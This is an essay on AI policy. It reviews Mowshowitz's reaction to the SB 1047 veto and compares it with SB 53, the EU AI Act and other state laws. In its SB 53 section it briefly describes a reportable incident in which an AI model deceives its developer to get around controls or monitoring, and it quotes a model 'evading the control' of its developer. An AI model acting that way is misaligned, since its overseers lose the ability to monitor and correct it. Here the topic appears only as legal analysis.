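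SB 1047 left unclear whether a developer would be liable for harm done with a small model distilled from its large one. The bill would have made the original developer responsible for modified copies of a covered model, but a distilled model is a new model, not a copy. The safety protocol had to address the chance that someone would use a covered model to create "another covered model" in a dangerous way, but a small model would have fallen below the thresholds for coverage. A court might still have found that releasing the large model "materially enabled" the harm.

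More recent research partly supports Newsom. Training compute still predicts abilities quite well across the full range of models, but much less well for any particular model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that general capabilities are strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that models at the 95th percentile of computing used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th.

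The same study also found large differences in how efficiently developers turned compute into benchmark performance. After allowing for the developer and the period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with about 2.4 × 10^24 operations would perform as well as an inefficient one trained with 10^26. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. Distillation may explain part of that gap, because Microsoft's small Phi models were trained partly on text that larger models had generated.

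A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated from Meta's first two generations of Llama models that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about four- or fivefold a year, though the uncertainty ranges from no improvement to tenfold. On the central estimates, an ability that first takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 about a year and a half later. The study left out distilled models because distillation could distort the link between ability and training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) likewise says that distillation separates what a deployed model can do from the size of the original training run.

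Legal thresholds count only training computation, so they also miss the computation a model does while answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which include o1. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found none that imposes a duty based on computation done while answering. It also cites work describing four ways to reach frontier abilities below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and spending more computation on answers. SB 1047 had a fine-tuning threshold, but it applied only to models the bill already covered.

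Some researchers oppose fixed compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Others defend them as a first filter. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a threshold spares everyone else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is an objective measure and lets regulators act early, while tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

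SB 1047's threshold could at best have helped temporarily. Dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the largest models, where the bill would have required developers to look for them. The public would then have had perhaps a year or two before much cheaper models caught up. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that training thresholds work only while models below them remain harmless. Newsom was right about that weakness, and the bill's fixed $100 million threshold made it worse.

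The danger of small models is still a poor argument for rules on uses. Such rules are as hard to enforce against a criminal group running a small model on its own computers as against one running a large model. A legislature worried about small models would have to lower the threshold, which would burden many more developers, or judge models by what they can do in tests. Mowshowitz saw a drawback in the second option too. SB 1047's standard was whether a model made possible some harm that people could not otherwise have done, and he expected a law that started from the danger of small models to use absolute standards instead.

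### Ball's case against rules on uses

Mowshowitz borrows much of his argument about cost from Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 but liked use-based regulation even less. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes an extreme version, with government rules for every industrial use of AI, and a milder one, in which businesses must assess an algorithm's effects before using it for "high stakes" decisions. He doubts that the milder version would stay mild. He says American policymakers tend to call almost everything valuable high stakes and already count casinos and ballparks as "critical infrastructure."

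He calls the result "regulatory neuroticism", in which officials keep documenting and assessing uses of AI whether or not this does any good. He asks readers to imagine filing paperwork with the government every time they want to do something new with a computer. Ball says an executive order from Newsom already requires would-be contractors for the state of California to document all their uses of generative AI.

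Ball and Mowshowitz therefore both think that rules on uses would spread across the economy and do little good, and both want people worried about catastrophe not to ally with groups that simply dislike AI. They disagree about what to do instead. Ball called the veto wise because the bill tried to do too much at once, and suggested splitting it into separate measures on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Mowshowitz thought SB 1047 was probably the best bill anyone would get.

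This dispute reflects an older disagreement between Ball and Mowshowitz. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, written about an early draft of the bill, Ball said they disagreed profoundly about existential risk and probably about the nature of intelligence. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival will accept a broad, flawed bill that others would want justified part by part. Ball still supported reporting requirements for frontier models and had recently argued for mandatory safety standards for models in particular industries, a kind of use-based rule.

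The two also disagreed about how to read a law. Ball assumed that officials would enforce SB 1047 more or less as written and stretch it where they could. Mowshowitz answered that nobody enforces laws so literally, and that critics were ignoring common sense. In the veto post he is less charitable to rules on uses, which he assumes will be vague and keep growing whether or not they make sense. He may be right about California, but Ball is more consistent, since he distrusts officials under both kinds of law.

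### The European comparison

Mowshowitz cites the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, as his example of use-based regulation gone wrong. He writes that without rules on compute or models, the only choices are an EU-style regime or doing essentially nothing.

The EU law regulates particular uses, but it also regulates models, as one reader pointed out in a comment on the post. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, have to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and keep them secure.

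That threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's and has no $100 million floor, so the EU's model rules cover more models than California's would have. The European Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. In the invented case, the developer would have duties under the Act before the clinic or the school downloaded anything. Mowshowitz can still object to the cost of the Act's rules on uses, but the Act is not an example of a regime that leaves frontier models unregulated. The Act also shows that a legislature can adopt both kinds of rule, which the post barely considers.

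### The bills Newsom did sign

As a sign of where California was heading, the post reprints a list of 18 AI bills Newsom signed in 2024, although Ball gives the governor's own count as 17. Mowshowitz says these bills mostly demanded that people "do or prevent X", without allowance for reasonable care.

Some of the bills fit that description. SB 1120, for example, requires health insurers that use AI to review treatment to base the decision on the patient's own clinical circumstances. SB 926, on sexually explicit fake images, does not fit, because it applies only to people who know or should know that sharing the image will cause serious distress. AB 2655, on deceptive election content, does not fit either, because it exempts platforms with fewer than a million users in California. Several of the rest put no duty on deployers, such as one that defines AI and one that requires a state commission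 to consider including AI literacy in school curriculum frameworks.

The law that worried Mowshowitz most was AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The duty falls on whoever makes or modifies a system, so it is not really a rule on uses. Because it has no size threshold, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) covers anyone who makes a generative AI system for the public or materially changes one, including by fine-tuning, even if the system is free. It exempts only systems used solely for security, systems used solely to fly aircraft, and defence systems supplied only to the federal government.

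If the clinic fine-tuned its downloaded model and offered the result to patients, it would probably become a developer under AB 2013. It would then have to publish a summary covering 12 topics, such as the sources or owners of the data, whether any of it was under copyright and whether the developer had bought or licensed it. Under SB 1047 the same clinic would have had no duties unless it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. (A hospital that adapted a model only for its own medical staff would escape, because AB 2013 does not count them as members of the public.)

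Mowshowitz thought most of the 12 topics harmless. He expected developers to explain the purpose of their data with something like "to help the system more accurately predict the next token". He worried about the questions on sources and rights, because a company that had to admit to scraping all of YouTube without permission would be easy to sue. He added that owners might feel compelled to sue, because he believed that failing to enforce a copyright endangers it. Readers pointed out that this risk applies to trademarks, not copyrights. Disclosure could still give copyright owners useful evidence, but they could ignore it without losing their rights.

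The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and so far the companies have not had to disclose much. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed only broad categories of data and named no specific datasets. OpenAI wrote that its data "may be protected by copyright".

Elon Musk's company xAI sued anyway, arguing that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California and argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that require accurate information about commercial products.

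xAI also says the law is too vague, which was one of Mowshowitz's general complaints about rules of this kind. When the appeals court heard the case on 18 November, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The court had not ruled ten days later, and the law remained in force.

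## What happened to the post's forecasts

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed another bill by Scott Wiener on the safety of the largest AI models. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the best test so far of what Mowshowitz predicted. He gave no probabilities or dates, and some of his forecasts were conditional, but most are definite enough to check:

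- Newsom would sign more AI laws, and they would have more effect than those of 2024.
- Unless politicians returned to rules based on compute and frontier models, the new laws would restrict uses of AI and fall hardest on small companies and academics.
- No later bill was likely to be better drafted, more carefully thought out or lighter in its demands than SB 1047.
- Opponents of SB 1047 who now favoured rules on uses would regret it.
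- If Donald Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, even minimal transparency would depend on voluntary commitments from the companies.

Mowshowitz also listed reasons why Newsom might come round, and he advised people worried about existential risk on how to choose their allies.

The first forecast came true within a year. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), and SB 53 was one of them.

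### The expert group's report

When Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li as an adviser, Mowshowitz concluded that Andreessen Horowitz had swayed Newsom and that he would pursue "the worst possible path", rules on how AI is used. Mowshowitz misjudged where Li's advice would lead. The group led by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes focused on frontier models because it understood Newsom's request that way, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues explain in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

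The group favoured public disclosure of safety practices, assessment by outsiders, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, but it did not endorse a particular bill. SB 1047 had contained all four measures in some form.

The report also supplied some of the evidence Newsom had asked for in his veto message. Bommasani and colleagues found that the case for worrying about biological weapons and loss of control had grown stronger since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test, and the company reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group argued that legislators could act on such evidence before a disaster, just as people can predict the harm a nuclear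 weapon would cause without seeing one explode.

The group's advice on thresholds partly supported each side of the 2024 argument. A law can select developers by their size, by the cost or compute of training, by how a model performs in tests, or by how many people use it. The group advised starting from the law's purpose and then asking when a developer can know whether the law applies to it. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it learns the test results only after training and the number of users only after release. A threshold based on users is therefore little use for a rule about how to train a model.

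Bommasani and colleagues concluded that lawmakers should not rely on compute alone. A compute threshold goes out of date quickly, misses the computation a model does while answering, and ignores how widely people use the model. They thought it might work best as a simple first filter. Test results and real-world impact were closer to what a safety law is meant to address, but there was no agreement on which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who is using it.

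They were also wary of generic thresholds based on a developer's size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could build a very influential model, and a size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. They wanted it to be possible to replace whatever measure a legislature chose, not just update the number.

### What SB 53 requires

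SB 53 follows some of this advice. According to the text on the legislative tracker GovBuddy, *SB 53* (2025), it applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. The law therefore uses a threshold based on company size, but combines it with one based on compute.

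Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. It must follow this framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

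A large developer must summarise its risk assessments in its release reports. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that developers only have to say whether and how they assess and manage the risks. The state does not decide what a good framework looks like.

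Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or injury. One kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

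SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act about a serious danger.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. It sets no fine for smaller frontier developers that fail to file required reports.

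| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training compute | More than 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Developer's revenue | Irrelevant | Most duties apply only above $500 million |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage for the main categories | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
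| Safety plan | Required before training, with reasonable care over its measures | Published framework, which the developer designs and must follow |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed, with a transparency report |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
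| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Computing clusters | Had to identify customers able to train a covered model | No duties |
| Changing the thresholds | A state agency could reset the compute figures | Only the legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

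The most important SB 1047 provisions missing from SB 53 are the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Suppose the company in the earlier example, which spent $200 million on training and then published its model's weights, has $1 billion in revenue. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessment, but allows the release if the company's own framework does.

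Under SB 53, the state could fine the company up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework or misleading the public about the risk. SB 1047 would have allowed up to $20 million for a first violation. Victims of an attack could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place.

SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because it has no $100 million minimum training cost. A startup that uses 10^26 operations to train a model for $30 million has to file the basic reports, whereas SB 1047 would have exempted it entirely.

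### Lighter than the "lightest" bill

Mowshowitz was wrong that SB 1047 was probably the lightest bill available. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its successor, SB 53, "much narrower than its predecessor" and described it as "light-touch", a phrase Mowshowitz had used himself. The bill came back weaker, not stronger as one of the people he quoted in 2024 had predicted. Mowshowitz had replied to that prediction that it would come back "wrong".

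Wiener's bill also kept getting weaker. Amendments in September 2025 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to adjust who was covered. According to the committee's analysis, these changes were meant to address the opposition's concerns.

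Opponents of SB 1047 therefore had little reason to regret the veto. A year later they faced a law without the provisions they had fought hardest, including the one that might have stopped companies from releasing powerful open-weight models. KQED summed up the result in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, though the Chamber of Progress opposed this version too.

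Mowshowitz's own later posts also contain no sign that OpenAI wished it had accepted SB 1047. In *OpenAI #15*, he accuses the company of lobbying in bad faith against SB 53, the following year's less strict bill, including in a letter to Newsom. He also accuses it of using Elon Musk's unrelated lawsuits as a pretext for legal attacks on SB 53's advocates.

Mowshowitz has a partial defence. His worst warnings applied only if politicians failed to return to compute thresholds and frontier models, and in California they did. He had also written that supporters might, in theory, come back with a "superior version" of the model-based approach. People who think a safety law needs audits and liability will say that SB 53 is lighter than SB 1047 but not better. But he presented SB 1047 as the industry's last good offer before something more burdensome, and the industry rejected it and got a less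 burdensome law.

### What the signature says about the veto

Newsom signed SB 53, although his 2024 objections apply to it as well. The law selects models by compute, regardless of how people use them, and its main duties apply only to large companies. The legislature acknowledged the gap Newsom had complained about. In one of the law's opening findings, as printed by GovBuddy, it wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

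Mowshowitz could argue only from a hypothetical bill, but in 2025 Newsom signed a real one that had the same supposed defect of narrow coverage and imposed much lighter duties. This strongly supports the view that narrow coverage was not the decisive reason for the veto.

Newsom may have changed his mind in the meantime. Mowshowitz had suggested this could happen if AI became a bigger political issue, a much more capable model appeared, or Newsom's advisers reconsidered. He also thought Newsom might come to understand why rules on how AI is used would not prevent a catastrophe, or start to take existential risk seriously. Another possible explanation for the veto was that powerful people had not wanted Wiener to have a big win, but this looks less likely now because Wiener also wrote SB 53.

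The advisers probably did matter. Li, who had attacked SB 1047, joined Cuéllar and Chayes in welcoming the new law in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the announcement by the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom. It credits their report, says the law balances safety with a thriving industry, and presents the law as filling a gap left by the federal government. It does not mention SB 1047 or the danger of small models.

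Newsom may have wanted a law now because he had changed his mind about the risks of frontier models, but that would not explain why the small-model problem stopped being an obstacle. The evidence for that problem had grown stronger, and his own experts had cited DeepSeek as a reason not to rely on company size. A defender could answer that a disclosure law promises less control than SB 1047 did, and so creates less of a "false sense of security". That is possible, but it would mean that how heavy the law's duties were mattered more than how many models it covered.

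The Center for AI Safety correctly predicted this outcome in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The newsletter attributed the 2024 veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying, and said Newsom was more likely to sign SB 53 because the bill required only transparency and drew on his own experts' work. The center is not neutral, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, had backed SB 1047, but it based its prediction on how much the bill required.

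Another veto from 2025 makes Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 harder to defend. SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers and job applicants when they used AI to make decisions such as hiring and firing. It regulated a high-risk use, as Newsom had seemed to want, but that was not enough for him to sign it. One veto does not show that he opposed such rules in general, and he did sign a law on companion chatbots that autumn.

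### Did the rules move to uses?

The forecast that AI law would turn from models to uses was only partly right, even in California. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, singled out SB 53 as unusual because it put duties on developers instead of deployers. The chatbot law put duties on deployers. In *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) counted six major technology bills that Newsom vetoed in 2025, alongside the many he signed. That mix of vetoes and signings does not match the ever-growing list of prohibitions Mowshowitz described, although he never said how quickly it would grow.

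His concern was better founded in other states, at least at first. A broad draft in Texas would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI to assess and document its effects. By the time Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas law in June 2025, legislators had narrowed it mainly to bans on certain deliberate abuses and some rules for government agencies. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025. So politicians did write the bills that Mowshowitz and Ball feared, but often weakened or vetoed them before they became law.

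Colorado is the main exception. Its law requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care that AI systems do not discriminate in important decisions, whereas Mowshowitz expected such laws to make absolute demands. Colorado enacted it in May 2024, four months before the SB 1047 veto, so the veto did not cause it. The state's legislators soon had doubts about the law, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

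New York followed the frontier-model approach instead. The RAISE Act, which MultiState describes as similar to SB 53, was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in October 2025. She signed it that December, after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. California and New York had then both chosen the kind of rule Mowshowitz preferred, though in a much weaker form than he wanted.

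### After Biden's order

Mowshowitz's forecast about the federal government held up well for a year. In January 2025, Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047. American law then no longer gave the government a general view of frontier developers' work, and for the rest of 2025 the developers' safety frameworks were mostly voluntary. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act requires disclosures to European regulators.

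Mowshowitz thought Meta in particular was unlikely to make and honour voluntary commitments. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Meta did make them, as did Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. But California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough, which is close to Mowshowitz's underlying worry. Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn the voluntary commitments into law.

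SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the reporting works, because incident reports, whistleblower reports and assessments of internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The state's anonymized yearly summaries do not begin until January 2027. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the thresholds are also due by then.

Mowshowitz worried that Washington would do too little about AI, but federal politicians soon tried to stop the states from regulating it. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. He failed, then revived the idea in a new proposal. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

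SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, if California approves one. MultiState thought similar laws in California and New York might be easier to defend against a federal challenge than either law alone.

### Allies and ballot measures

After the veto, Rob Wiblin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" behind one large bill that also addressed the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Mowshowitz expected many to be tempted. He thought compromise was acceptable if the bill also contained what safety advocates needed, but he told them never to support a harmful bill in order to hurt the industry. He feared that larger political groups would otherwise write the laws and leave out existential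 risk.

The coalition behind SB 53 did become broad. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists civil society groups, labour, AI safety organisations and Anthropic among the bill's supporters. But they backed a narrow bill about catastrophic risk rather than an omnibus, and the final text explicitly includes a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. In this case safety advocates found allies and kept their subject, but gave up enforcement.

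Mowshowitz also considered the opposite tactic, in which supporters could call Newsom's bluff by taking him at his word and returning with a far stronger bill that covered everyone. Wiener instead proposed a less demanding bill, which Newsom signed.

Mowshowitz's most emphatic advice was not to put the issue to California's voters in a ballot measure. He wrote "seriously please don't do it" but gave no real argument. One reader asked how a ballot measure could be worse than the veto, which Mowshowitz himself had said increased the risk to human survival. Another, commenting on the LessWrong copy of the post, expected such a measure to pass easily.

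He could have argued, with good reason, that California's legislature generally cannot amend a law passed by the voters unless the measure permits it, so a mistake in a compute threshold could last for years. An easy win is also less certain than the reader supposed. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

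The legislature passed a frontier-model law the year after the veto, so supporters of SB 1047 did not need a ballot measure for that. Keeping the bill's audits and duty of reasonable care might have required a ballot measure.
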